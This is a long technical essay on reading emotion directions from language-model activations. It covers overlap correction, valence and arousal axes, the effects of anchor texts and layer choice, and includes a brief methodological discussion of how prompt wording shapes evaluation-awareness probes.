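Suppose the joy direction j and the sadness direction s both have length one, and their cosine is −0.6. An activation, measured from a suitable zero, contains two units of joy and one of sadness:

x = 2j + 1s

Projecting x onto j gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.6) = 1.4. Projecting it onto s gives 2 × (−0.6) + 1 × 1 = −0.2. The joy reading is too low, and the sadness reading is negative even though the state contains sadness. Each projection includes a contribution from the other emotion, so projections equal coordinates only when the two directions are perpendicular.

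The correction uses the matrix of dot products between the directions, G. If p is the list of projections and c the list of coordinates, then p = Gc, so c = G⁻¹p. In this example, G has 1s on its diagonal and −0.6 elsewhere, and the correction works out as:

joy = [1.4 + 0.6 × (−0.2)] ÷ 0.64 = 2

sadness = [−0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4] ÷ 0.64 = 1

The divisor is 1 − 0.6². *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives an equivalent procedure for any number of directions, as long as none is a combination of the others. The procedure finds perpendicular axes for the space the directions span, then solves for the amount of each original direction. It sets aside the part of the activation outside that space.

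The AI Mood Ring makes a similar correction by removing from each vector the part it shares with the other six. Here, removing the sadness component from j leaves j + 0.6s, which has length 0.8. Rescaled to length one, this vector gives the mixed state a joy reading of 1.6, which is the correct coordinate multiplied by 0.8. The multiplier is smaller for emotions that overlap more with the others, so the axes end up with different units. Sun and colleagues use Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization to make their valence and arousal axes perpendicular. This keeps the first axis unchanged and removes from the second the part they share, so the order of the axes affects what the second one measures.

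The correction also amplifies noise. If an activation is equally noisy in every direction, the corrected joy coordinate in this example is 1.25 times as noisy as the plain projection. For "joyful" and "happy", whose vectors had a cosine of 0.977 in Gemma, the factor would be about 4.7. The corrected values also depend on which axes are included. An activation that points exactly along "happy" has a joyful coordinate of 0.98 when "joyful" is the only axis, but 0 once "happy" is added.

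The correction is impossible with the full list of emotion vectors. The vectors add up to zero, so each one equals minus the sum of the others, and the matrix G has no inverse. If the list held only joy and sadness, each vector would be the negative of the other, and a researcher could not separate the two at all. A usable coordinate system needs a small set of axes that are reasonably far apart.

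Some of the overlap comes from the texts or images used to compute the directions. An airplane direction computed from photographs will also capture sky, because the two usually appear together. Zhou and Gerych tested how much they could correct this in embeddings from a model that matches images with text. They labelled photographs with 256 concepts and estimated all their effects jointly, so that each direction reflected what its concept added once the others were accounted for. To test whether the coordinates could be added, they summed an image's coordinates for ten of its attributes and used the total to search for that image among 278.

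| Directions | Typical overlap (cosine) | Correct image in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Joint estimates | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Joint estimates, made exactly perpendicular | 0 | 65.7% |
| Joint estimates, embeddings retrained to separate them | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Making the axes perpendicular gave only about half of the possible improvement, presumably because the concepts still overlapped in the embeddings. Retraining a language model's activations would change the model being studied, so it isn't an option for someone who wants to read an existing one. The simple group averages were also better than the retrained version at detecting single concepts, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.868, because a direction can use sky as a clue that an airplane is present. For the same reason, the direction that best detects joy may be a poor coordinate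 for it.

### Are joy and sadness two ends of one scale?

A single joy–sadness axis discards some of this information. In the example, j − s has a length of about 1.79, so projecting the mixed state onto it gives (1.4 + 0.2) ÷ 1.79 ≈ 0.89. A state with one unit of joy and no sadness also gives 0.89, because the projection depends only on the difference between the amounts of joy and sadness.

| State | Joy projection | Sadness projection | Corrected coordinates | Single-axis reading |
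|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 joy, 1 sadness | 1.4 | −0.2 | 2, 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 joy, 0 sadness | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 joy, 2 sadness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A net score can't distinguish strong conflicting feelings from weak ones, which psychologists call the ambivalence–indifference problem. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) addresses it with the index (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P and N are the strengths of the positive and negative feelings. The index is 0.5 for the mixed state in the first row and −0.5 for joy alone. With the uncorrected projections, the index for the mixed state is −1.0, which looks like a state with no conflict. Keeping two axes therefore helps only if we also correct for their overlap.

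How much this matters depends partly on whether joy and sadness can occur together, which psychologists dispute. Russell places them on roughly opposite sides of his circle and represents a person's state as a single point, so an even mixture of the two would look neutral. Sun and colleagues note that Russell's dimensions describe "core affect", a continuous background feeling that becomes an emotion when a person attributes it to a cause and labels it. On this view, someone could have one core affect and still name two emotions.

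Other psychologists argue that positive and negative feelings can occur at the same time. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) cites work by Larsen and McGraw on combinations such as happiness with sadness and disgust with amusement. Some researchers therefore ask people to rate positive and negative feelings separately.

Two further positions challenge any two-axis map. In 2017, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner reported 27 categories of emotion in people's descriptions of their feelings, connected by continuous gradients. If they are right, a map needs many more axes. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that people construct emotions from concepts and context, so two instances of joy need not share a fixed pattern. On this view, even a joy axis alone may fit some situations much better than others. These theories are about people, however, and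 a language model might represent joy and sadness as opposites simply because writers usually treat them that way.

Positive and negative emotions usually don't appear together in written text, but there are many exceptions. Öhman and Mohammad found that when a GoEmotions annotator gave one comment several emotions, the labels mixed positive and negative 16.3% of the time, compared with the 39.5% expected from random combinations. When sadness was one of the labels, however, 33.0% of these judgments also included a positive emotion. They then used emotion labels alone to predict whether tweets were positive or negative. Among tweets that people had rated as clearly one or the other, those with both positive and negative emotions made up 9.0% of cases but 54.8% of errors. These results are about labels, not activations, but a net valence reading from activations would probably also be least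 reliable on text with mixed emotions.

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tested whether three small Llama and Qwen models process good and bad news differently, using sets of sentences about the same event, such as an acceptance, a rejection and a neutral email from a PhD program. Copying activations from the emotional version into the neutral one had the largest effect at 53 to 66% of the model's depth for good news and at 14 to 27% for bad news. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the models process positive and negative valence through distinct pathways.

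The measure makes that conclusion uncertain. It compared the probability of positive reply words with that of supposedly negative ones, but the negative list included "okay", "noted" and "received". The peak was defined as the layer with the maximum change in this score. If decreases counted as negative numbers, the peak for bad news would be the layer where the copied activations lowered the score least, which could easily be an early layer. Even a real difference in depth would not show that the two kinds of valence have separate axes at the layer where someone reads them.

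In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) measured happiness and sadness separately. After each sentence of a short story, they had Llama 3.1 8B rate the story so far from 0 to 10 on six emotions. In one story, happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole, and sadness rose when he later found frightened creatures trapped further down. A single axis from happiness to sadness would show both events as movement toward sadness. Probes on layer 9 activations predicted the six ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that separate axes are feasible, but they did not test mixed emotions specifically, and plainly happy or sad passages might account for most of the accuracy.

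Some work on synthetic speech assumes that emotions can be added. *CoCoEmo* (2026) and *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) both describe building a mixed emotion as a weighted sum of single-emotion vectors, with weights that add up to one. This method puts a mixture into a model, but it doesn't establish that a mixture already in the activations can be read out. Hollowell lists a related open experiment, which would test whether summed emotion vectors in Gemma blend or interfere with each other. A direct test of reading would check whether the corrected coordinates follow people's separate ratings of joy and sadness in the same texts, including texts where both are high.

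### Arousal depends on the list of emotions

Replacing joy and sadness with valence and arousal avoids some of these problems, but arousal is hard to find. Sun and colleagues extracted vectors for the 27 GoEmotions categories in Llama 3.1 8B. One principal component was enough to capture valence, correlating at up to 0.89 with the model's own ratings of the emotion words. The best single component for arousal reached only 0.54.

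Hollowell's second component had correlated with human arousal ratings at 0.67, so the two studies seemed to disagree. To find out why, he repeated his analysis on random sets of 27 emotions from his list of 171. The median correlation fell to 0.43, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. In two-thirds of the sets, arousal was no longer mainly on the second component. He kept the model, stories and layer the same, so the shorter list was enough to reproduce the weak result.

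When two principal components account for similar amounts of variation, a small change in the data can rotate one into the other. In Gemma, the third component accounted for 11.6% of the variation among the emotion vectors, close to the second's 13.4%. Using both raised the correlation with arousal from 0.67 to 0.75. Arousal also varies with the layer, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found that it varies with the source of the stories. A tool should therefore not assume that the second component measures arousal.

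The alternative is to fit an axis to ratings. Sun and colleagues combined several components using ridge regression, which discourages large weights, and raised the correlation to 0.87 for arousal and 0.97 for valence. With only 27 emotions, though, a combination of several components can match the ratings partly by chance. Fitting the axes to human ratings instead of the model's own gave similar valence axes, with cosines above 0.90 at every layer, but the lower bound for arousal was only 0.65.

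Sun and colleagues also compared the axes with human ratings of 44,728 single words. At the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They suggest, plausibly, that arousal depends on a situation that isolated words do not supply. Still, these results support using the valence axis to roughly order new items and give much less support for using the arousal axis that way.

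### How curved is the emotion space?

Straight axes can also mislead if emotions lie along a curve, because two states can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Choi and Weber measured this in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* for 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B and 16 in Mistral-7B. They treated two emotions as far apart if a classifier could easily tell their activations apart. They then linked each emotion to its nearest neighbors and compared the shortest route through the links with the straight-line distance.

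For the middle 80% of comparisons, the route was 1.00 to 1.80 times as long as the straight line in Gemma and 0.80 to 1.42 times as long in Mistral. In ordinary space, a route can't be shorter than a straight line, so the values below 1 presumably reflect approximations in the method. Classifier accuracy is also an imperfect measure of distance because it can't exceed 100%, however far apart two emotions are.

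Allowing for curvature clearly improved the map only when it had one dimension. In that case, the median improvement in the score for preserving neighbors was 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With more dimensions, the difference was generally below 0.03. Choi and Weber suggest that the emotions form a V, with neutral at the bottom and increasingly intense positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Straightening the V into a line helps when the map has only one axis, but two straight axes can represent the V as it is. They describe the space as "almost Euclidean", so straight axes seem adequate at this level of detail.

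They also found the variation spread over many dimensions. By one measure, about 17 axes share the variation in Gemma and 9 to 14 in Mistral, though some of this may be noise. For a two-dimensional map, the missing dimensions are probably a bigger problem than the curvature.

The V also differs from the circle that Sun and colleagues report, even though both studies used GoEmotions. The circle was fairly loose, since even at the best layer of each model, the standard deviation of the emotions' distances from the centre was 25 to 36% of the average distance. Hollowell found only a weak V in his 171 vectors, with a correlation of 0.24 between how extreme an emotion's valence was and its position on the second component. Neither shape is well enough supported to build into a map.

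Work that follows stories over time puts more emphasis on curvature. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plain-language account of *Stories in Space* by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes emotions as lying along "a curved structure" and stories as tracing paths across it. Bigelow and colleagues drew these surfaces with UMAP, which tries to keep neighboring points together but can distort the distances between points, so a curve in the plot may come from UMAP as well as the model.

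Their linear probes predicted the ratings well, so reading the emotions did not require the curved surface. But each probe needed a flexible increasing curve to convert its output to the rating scale. That curve preserves the order of the outputs but can change the spacing between them, so the accuracy after calibration doesn't show that equal steps along the original direction correspond to equal changes in the rating.

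The emotion results look less distinctive when compared with those for unrelated concepts. For emotions, distances in the map of ratings correlated at 0.92 with distances in the map of activations. For an arbitrary group of concepts, the correlation was 0.71, and the probes' typical error was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for emotions. Much of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's general ability to represent whatever it is asked to rate, though the map's resemblance to human valence and arousal is more specific to emotions.

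### Shared components and the rest of the activation

Activations often share a large component regardless of the text. This is called anisotropy, and researchers can measure it as the average cosine similarity between activations from unrelated texts. Jeong found an extreme value of 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B.

Suppose each activation is a shared vector of length 100 plus an individual part that points in a random direction for each text. An average cosine of 0.997 between activations means that the individual part has a length of only about 5.5. If the shared vector has a cosine of just 0.02 to the joy direction, it adds 2 to the joy reading of every text. A text whose individual part has a cosine of 0.2 to joy gets only another 1.1 from that part, so most of its reading still comes from the vector that all texts share.

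Subtracting the average activation removes the constant 2, so anisotropy is largely a problem of choosing the zero point. But what remains may still be unreliable. Jeong had already subtracted the average over his 21 categories from each emotion vector, and the Gemma base model's results still didn't match those of any other model. Rescaling the tables of similarities afterwards cannot help, because stretching or shifting one set of values doesn't change its correlation with another. Jeong recommends reporting the average cosine with every comparison and treating models above 0.95 as unreliable. Anisotropy tended to fall with model size (rank correlation −0.88), but his largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

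Even with a good zero, the axes may cover only a small part of the activation. To find that share, we multiply each corrected coordinate by its projection, add the products, and divide by the squared length of the activation measured from zero. For the mixed state, the sum is 2 × 1.4 + 1 × (−0.2) = 2.6. If this state were part of a larger activation of length 10, the joy–sadness plane would cover 2.6 ÷ 10², or 2.6%, of the activation's squared length.

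Random directions give a baseline for judging such a share. If an activation with 5,120 entries were equally likely to point any way, two random directions would cover about 0.04% of it. A set of 171 vectors that add up to zero spans at most 170 dimensions, and 170 random directions would cover about 3.7% of such an activation in Gemma 2 27B, where each activation has 4,608 entries. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so random directions matched for that variation would be a fairer comparison.

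Hollowell's first component accounts for 26.7% of the variation among 171 averaged emotion vectors, but it could account for a far smaller share of a single token's activation. Studies usually report the first kind of percentage.

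## How the anchor texts change the direction

Every emotion direction depends on its *anchor texts*, the stories, prompts or comments that stand for each emotion. Subtracting the average activation of the sad texts from that of the joyful ones keeps every average difference between the two sets, including differences that have nothing to do with emotion. Suppose 70% of the joyful stories contain dialogue, against 40% of the sad ones, and dialogue shifts a story's activation by a vector q. Then:

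μ(joy) − μ(sadness) = emotional difference + 0.3q

If q is five times as long as the emotional difference, then 0.3q is 1.5 times as long, and the "joy" direction mostly measures dialogue. Adding more stories with the same patterns would only make the estimate of this mixture more precise. Removing the components found in neutral text helps only if dialogue also varies a lot in that text.

Besides using the same topics for every emotion, researchers can restrict how the stories are written. Under the story prompt in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the writer must not use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, and should convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. This stops the direction from simply detecting the word "afraid", but it makes other cues more likely. If frightened characters nearly always have trembling hands, the fear direction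 will partly measure descriptions of hands. The prompt also calls for a mix of first-person and third-person narration but doesn't set the proportions, so these could differ between emotions too.

Human-written text doesn't have a model's storytelling habits, but its topics aren't balanced across emotions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models from 7,417 Reddit comments in the GoEmotions dataset, each with a single emotion label. Grateful comments probably differ from angry ones in subject and length, and many grateful comments presumably contain the word "thanks". As a safeguard, the researchers tested the directions on held-out comments and on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations, and chose the layer using the worse of the two results.

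A classifier trained on the eight readings labelled tweets as positive or negative with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. The directions therefore also capture information about sentiment in another kind of text. But the classifier could give each of the eight readings any weight, so its accuracy is only weak evidence about whether the joy reading alone would transfer.

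### Who wrote the stories

Hollowell computed his Gemma 2 27B vectors from stories written by Claude, as in the original study, and describes his results as being about "Claude-rendered emotion". Keeping the same writer makes Gemma easier to compare with Claude, because if each model wrote its own stories, differences in how the models write would be mixed up with differences in how they read. But results from a single writer can't show how much the choice of writer matters.

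*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a paper by researchers at ETH Zurich, separately varies which model writes the stories and which model reads them. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, and both models then read both collections. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer between the first principal component and human valence ratings, and between the second component and arousal ratings.

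| Model reading | Model that wrote the stories | Peak valence correlation | Peak arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's raised the valence correlation by about 0.04 in each model and roughly doubled the arousal correlation. At layer 23 of Apertus, the valence correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.75 and the arousal correlation from 0.15 to 0.42, so the choice of layer does not explain the gains. Gemma's stories worked better in both models, so the gains also can't come from each model's own stories working best for that model.

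The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they did not test this. The Apertus stories are also longer, averaging about 215 words compared with 144 for Gemma. Each writer produced only nine stories per emotion, so chance differences in plot could matter too. A second batch from each would show how much. The researchers looked for arousal only on the second component. In Gemma 2, arousal was partly on the third, so the Apertus stories may contain arousal cues that this test missed.

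The two collections may give different valence axes even though the valence result is steadier. If two axes correlate with the same ratings at 0.72 and 0.75, the correlation between their orderings of the emotions could be as low as 0.08. The actual agreement is probably much higher, but measuring it requires comparing the two axes directly.

### Reading, writing and numerical precision

Researchers can also have a model write its own anchor texts and record its activations as it writes. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared this with having the model read prepared texts. In the writing method, a model wrote ten stories for each of 20 emotions, and Jeong recorded the activation halfway through each story. In the reading method, the model read three passages per emotion, and Jeong recorded the activation at the last token.

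Jeong treated a lower average cosine between the emotion vectors as better separation. Writing gave the lower value in all seven models where he tried both methods, for example 0.36 against 0.67 in SmolLM2 1.7B. But unrelated plots in the stories would also lower the cosine, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean a better measure of emotion. The methods also differed in the number of texts, who wrote them and the token position.

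In SmolLM2, leaving out one text at a time changed the average cosine by only about 0.003. Jeong reports a p-value of 0.007 for the difference between the methods, but the test treats the leave-one-out results as independent although they share most of their texts, so it overstates the evidence. An outside emotion classifier gave the intended label to 14 of the 15 passages about basic emotions, but to only 13 of the other 45. Jeong attributes the lower rate to the classifier having only seven categories, which is reasonable but leaves those 45 passages without an independent check.

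In his study of shared emotion geometry, Jeong changed the method, the numerical precision and the writing settings in two instruction-tuned models. The table gives the rank correlations between the resulting patterns of similarity among the emotions. As in the earlier comparisons of geometry, rotation does not affect these correlations, so they do not compare the directions themselves.

| Comparison | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
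|---|---|---|
| Reading vs writing, both with 16-bit numbers | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| 16-bit vs 8-bit numbers, both writing | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| One set of writing settings vs another | 0.019 | 0.033 |

The last row looks alarming, but Jeong changed eight settings together:

- the number of prompts
- the number of samples
- whether the model picked the likeliest token or sampled at random
- the maximum length
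- the token position
- the layer
- whether the prompt used the model's chat format
- the average he subtracted

The result shows that "we extracted the vectors while the model was writing" is too vague for someone else to reproduce the extraction. He notes that he did not isolate the effect of each setting, so we can't conclude that changing any single one, such as the maximum length, would destroy the agreement.

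Noise could also account for much of the difference. One configuration used five prompts with ten samples, while the other used one prompt and one sample. A vector computed from a single randomly sampled story will reflect that story's plot as well as its emotion. Without knowing how closely each configuration's results would match on a rerun, we can't tell whether the two measured different things or one was just very noisy.

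Jeong's precision comparison has a similar problem, because the anchor texts probably differed as well as the arithmetic. The model wrote its stories separately at each precision. 8-bit formats save memory by rounding numbers more coarsely than 16-bit ones, and a difference in rounding can change one word of a story and therefore the text that follows.

Hollowell ran the same stories through Gemma 2 27B in 16-bit and 32-bit formats, and the matching emotion vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.99998. Switching between those formats is a milder change than going down to 8 bits, so this result doesn't rule out a real effect in Jeong's models. Running one saved set of stories at both precisions would show whether the effect is real.

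The Mistral results are another reason for caution. The 16-bit reading results agreed better with the 8-bit writing results (0.409) than with the 16-bit writing results (0.091), even though the comparison with 8-bit writing changed the precision as well as the method. The effects of method and precision are therefore not simply additive, and the 16-bit stories may have been an unusually poor sample.

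### The same tasks with different introductions

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran a cleaner experiment on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers look for a direction that represents it by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël asked how much the wording of those prompts matters.

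Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, or "deployment". One test introduction describes a trial that human supervisors are watching. The deployment introductions include an agent partway through a job, a production service answering an app's requests, and a private chat. He paired each test introduction with each deployment introduction, which gave 36 pairs. For each pair, he put the two introductions before the same tasks and subtracted one average activation from the other. He did this in ten open models from four families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

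When he used the same pair of introductions on two separate halves of the tasks, the two directions had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all pairs, 40% was specific to the test introduction and 32% to the deployment introduction. These percentages imply that two directions with neither introduction in common would have a cosine of about 0.27, which is below the 0.37 average because that average includes directions that share one introduction.

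The choice of introductions also changed whether the scores rose or fell with model size. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 test and deployment prompts, then correlated the scores with model size in four Qwen2.5 models. Across the 36 pairs of introductions, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It changed from −0.82 to +0.94 when the agent introduction replaced the private chat and the supervised-trial introduction stayed the same.

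Four models are very few for a correlation, but noise in the scoring does not explain most of the differences between pairs. Noël estimated each pair's trend with model size separately on two halves of the 400 prompts, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.776. That corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for all 400.

He estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine pairs of introductions if the models differ as much as published scores imply. With the smaller differences he measured in Qwen2.5, no number of pairs would be enough without more test prompts. A later run on OLMo-2 models gave an estimate of ten pairs.

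The test prompts were also confounded. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.993. Noël also rebuilt an earlier study's directions using shuffled labels, and they still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. A direction can therefore score well on such a test without representing evaluation awareness.

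Noël's numbers may not apply to emotions. He designed the introductions himself, so they are not a random sample of what researchers write, and his main estimates of variation come from four models. He also did not test whether the models represent being evaluated at all. The closest emotion example is the AI Mood Ring, which uses system prompts to call for each emotion. Even if two halves of the responses gave almost the same joy vector, rewording the joy prompt might give a quite different one. Steering vectors have the same problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between directions computed from the same datasets with different types of prompt.

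Story collections are more varied, which makes them noisier but possibly less tied to one wording. Noël found this pattern in another study's anchor texts, which differed in form. A single text from that study gave a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction, compared with 0.9925 in his own design, but two halves of the collection agreed at 0.931.

### A valence axis from nine emotion names

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built a valence axis from varied passages. He prepared about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions (anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration and tenderness) and for neutral. He recorded the activation at the final token of each passage, averaged these within each category, and subtracted the mean of the nine averages from each one. The axis is the first principal component of the nine centered averages.

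In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, readings on this axis separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.772. A classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 0.828, so the cheaper axis performed fairly well. It needed many passages, though:

| Texts per category | 1 (the name alone) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

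Going from 30 to 50 passages added 0.04, about as much as going from 20 to 30, so a larger collection might do better still, although Radwan describes the gains as levelling off by 50. In Noël's design, one task was enough to determine the direction because every task came with the same introduction. Radwan's passages each have their own characters and events, and it takes dozens of examples to average these out.

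He calls the axis "label-free" because he computed it without labelling any text as positive or negative, but sorting passages by emotion is a form of labelling. He also chose the layer by how well the axis classified labelled film reviews. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so he needed labels to decide which end was positive. A language model helped draft about 60% of the passages. He used only one collection of passages, so the results show how the axis depends on the number of passages but not on who wrote them.

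Radwan's method also does not always find valence. When he applied it to a model of human brain recordings, the first component put joy (+0.71) and fear (+0.69) at the same end, which looks more like arousal. Its AUROC for valence was 0.512, and he replaced it with an axis fitted to labels. Anyone who uses the method with other anchor texts therefore has to check that the first component is still valence.

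### Separating noise from real disagreement

Two anchor sets can give different joy–sadness directions either because each contains too few texts or because they measure different things. A researcher can distinguish between these explanations.

1. Build several anchor sets independently, for example stories by two different models, human-written comments and first-person conversations. Within each set, use the same topics for joy and sadness, and match the length and the narrator as far as possible.
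2. Have another model paraphrase one set while keeping its events and emotions. Comparing the directions before and after shows how much depends on the wording.
3. Divide each set into halves by topic, so that no topic appears in both. Compute a direction from each half, subtracting only averages from that half, and find the cosine between the two. Repeat this for many random divisions and take the average, h.
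4. Estimate the *split-half reliability* of the full set, which is the cosine we would expect between its direction and one from a new set of the same size and kind:

   R = 2h ÷ (1 + h)

5. Find the cosine between the directions from two different sets, and correct it for noise:

   corrected cosine = observed cosine ÷ √(R₁ × R₂)

Step 4 applies the Spearman–Brown formula, which Noël used to get from 0.776 to 0.874. This step is necessary because a direction computed from half the texts is noisier than one computed from all of them.

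Suppose the directions from two halves of a Claude-written set have an average cosine of 0.67, and those from two halves of a human-written set have 0.60. The formula gives reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. If both sets measured the same direction, noise alone would lower their expected cosine to √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.77. The observed cosine is 0.60, so some of the disagreement is real. The corrected cosine is 0.60 ÷ 0.77, which is also 0.77. Even with unlimited texts of both kinds, the two directions would be about 39 degrees apart.

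The directions in Noël's experiment had an average cosine of 0.37 even though they were nearly free of noise, so the correction changes almost nothing there. When the reliabilities are close to zero, small errors in them produce large changes in the result, so the correction is of little use.

High reliability also doesn't show that a direction measures joy. If Claude gives joyful characters more dialogue on every topic, both halves of a Claude-written set will contain the extra dialogue, and the directions computed from them will agree partly because of it. Agreement between independent sets therefore matters more than agreement within one set.

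If the sets agree reasonably well, the researcher can rescale their directions to length one and average them, which reduces the influence of any one set. If the directions from k sets have an average pairwise cosine of c, the reliability of their average is kc ÷ [1 + (k − 1)c]. With a cosine of 0.60, three sets give a reliability of 0.82 and five give 0.88. With 0.27, the figure estimated from Noël's results, even ten sets give only 0.79. Averaging can't remove a difference that all the sets share, so if the joyful texts are livelier than the sad ones in every set, the averaged axis will still partly measure arousal.

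## How the choice of layer changes the reading

A joy–sadness direction belongs to a single layer, even when it is averaged over several good anchor sets. A model with 46 layers has 46 such directions, and a researcher who shows a single map has picked one of them. These directions can differ from layer to layer. A later layer can contain information that an earlier one lacks, and it can represent the information they share along a different direction.

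Suppose that a model's early activations for joyful and sad stories differ mainly because of the stories' words, such as "laughed" and "funeral", and that its later activations differ because of what happens to the characters. A difference of means at layer 5 would then measure vocabulary, while one at layer 30 would measure the outcome. Both would separate the stories, because the words and the outcome usually match. They would disagree when the two don't match, as in a story where everyone laughs at a funeral.

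### From words to context

To compare layers, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 several texts whose emotion changes while nearly all the words stay the same. In one, a user says they feel great and pain-free after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 mg in one version and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no clear difference in the reading for "terrified". In later layers the reading was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was widest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply.

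The user is cheerful in both versions, so the late-layer reading doesn't reflect the feeling the user expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. The two messages would have almost the same coordinates in an early layer, but one of them would show up as alarming in a late layer.

In another pair of messages, the user says their marriage has been going either "really hard" or "really good", then describes the same anniversary party. In early layers, the "happy" reading differed most at the changed word and hardly at all over the shared words about the party. In later layers, some of the difference remained through those shared words, and it was large again at the colon. A late-layer reading on a phrase like "live music" therefore depends partly on what the user wrote a sentence earlier.

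To test negation, Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who were feeling an emotion with users who were not. At the emotion word itself, early layers gave similar positive readings in both cases, and the negated reading fell to near zero only by the late layers. At the colon, the readings also differed only in later layers. But at "now", the last word of the user's statement, they already differed in early layers. The layer at which "not" takes effect therefore depends on the token, and an early-layer display could easily colour the last word of "not happy" as happy.

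A similar pattern appeared in 16 scenarios about two people with different emotions. When a later sentence referred to one of them with a word such as "her", the reading for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers reflect the emotional content of nearby words, while later layers represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce. This is partly why they took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through the model. The dose and marriage results are good evidence that context matters more in later layers, but each comes from a single scenario in one model, so we can't use them to identify the layer where the change happens.

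### Where valence appears in different models

The layer two-thirds of the way through is not a safe default for other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* measured the correlation between the first principal component and human valence ratings at nearly every layer of Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, and Apertus-8B, which has 32. These are the results at matching depths when both models read the stories written by Gemma:

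| Depth | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 0.67 (layer 4) | 0.09 (layer 3) |
| About 38% | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.09 (layer 12) |
| 50% | 0.14 (layer 21) | 0.10 (layer 16) |
| About 66% | 0.10 (layer 28) | 0.57 (layer 21) |
| About 95% | 0.18 (layer 40) | 0.76 (layer 30) |

Gemma's correlation is highest at layer 16 and drops to 0.14 at layer 17. In Apertus it stays near zero for the first half of the model, then rises from 0.20 at layer 20 to 0.72 at layer 22. Someone who followed the Claude study and measured two-thirds of the way through each model would have concluded that Gemma barely represents valence, and would have measured Apertus in the middle of its steep rise. The two models differ in architecture, training data and later training, so the comparison can't show which of these causes the difference.

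The layer where the emotion geometry settles also differs within one model family. Hollowell studied six Gemma 2 models and defined this layer as the first where the pattern of cosines agrees with that of his main analysis layer at 0.97 or more, and continues to do so for three layers. It was layer 7 of 26 in the 2-billion-parameter models, layer 9 or 10 of 42 in the 9-billion models and layer 23 of 46 in the 27-billion models.

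He also converted each emotion vector into scores for all 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, to see at which layer the emotion's own word begins to rank highly. In the two largest models, the typical emotion word first entered the top 10,000 at layer 23, where the geometry also settled. In the smaller models, it was already in the top 10,000 after the first layer. But the match at layer 23 depends on the threshold, since the typical word didn't reach the top 1,000 until layer 29.

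Jeong recommends the middle layer for small models, based on four layers of SmolLM2 1.7B. The average cosine between his 20 emotion vectors was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24, the last. He again treats a low cosine as good separation. He also describes the U-shaped curve as independent of architecture, but four layers of one model are too few to support that claim.

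The curve may also reflect a general difference between emotional stories and neutral text. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text from each emotion's average, so all his vectors include this difference. If it is large at layers 6 and 24, the cosines there will be high even if the emotions are easy to tell apart. Subtracting the mean over the 20 emotions instead would bring the average cosine to about −0.05 at every layer, assuming vectors of equal length, and the U would disappear.

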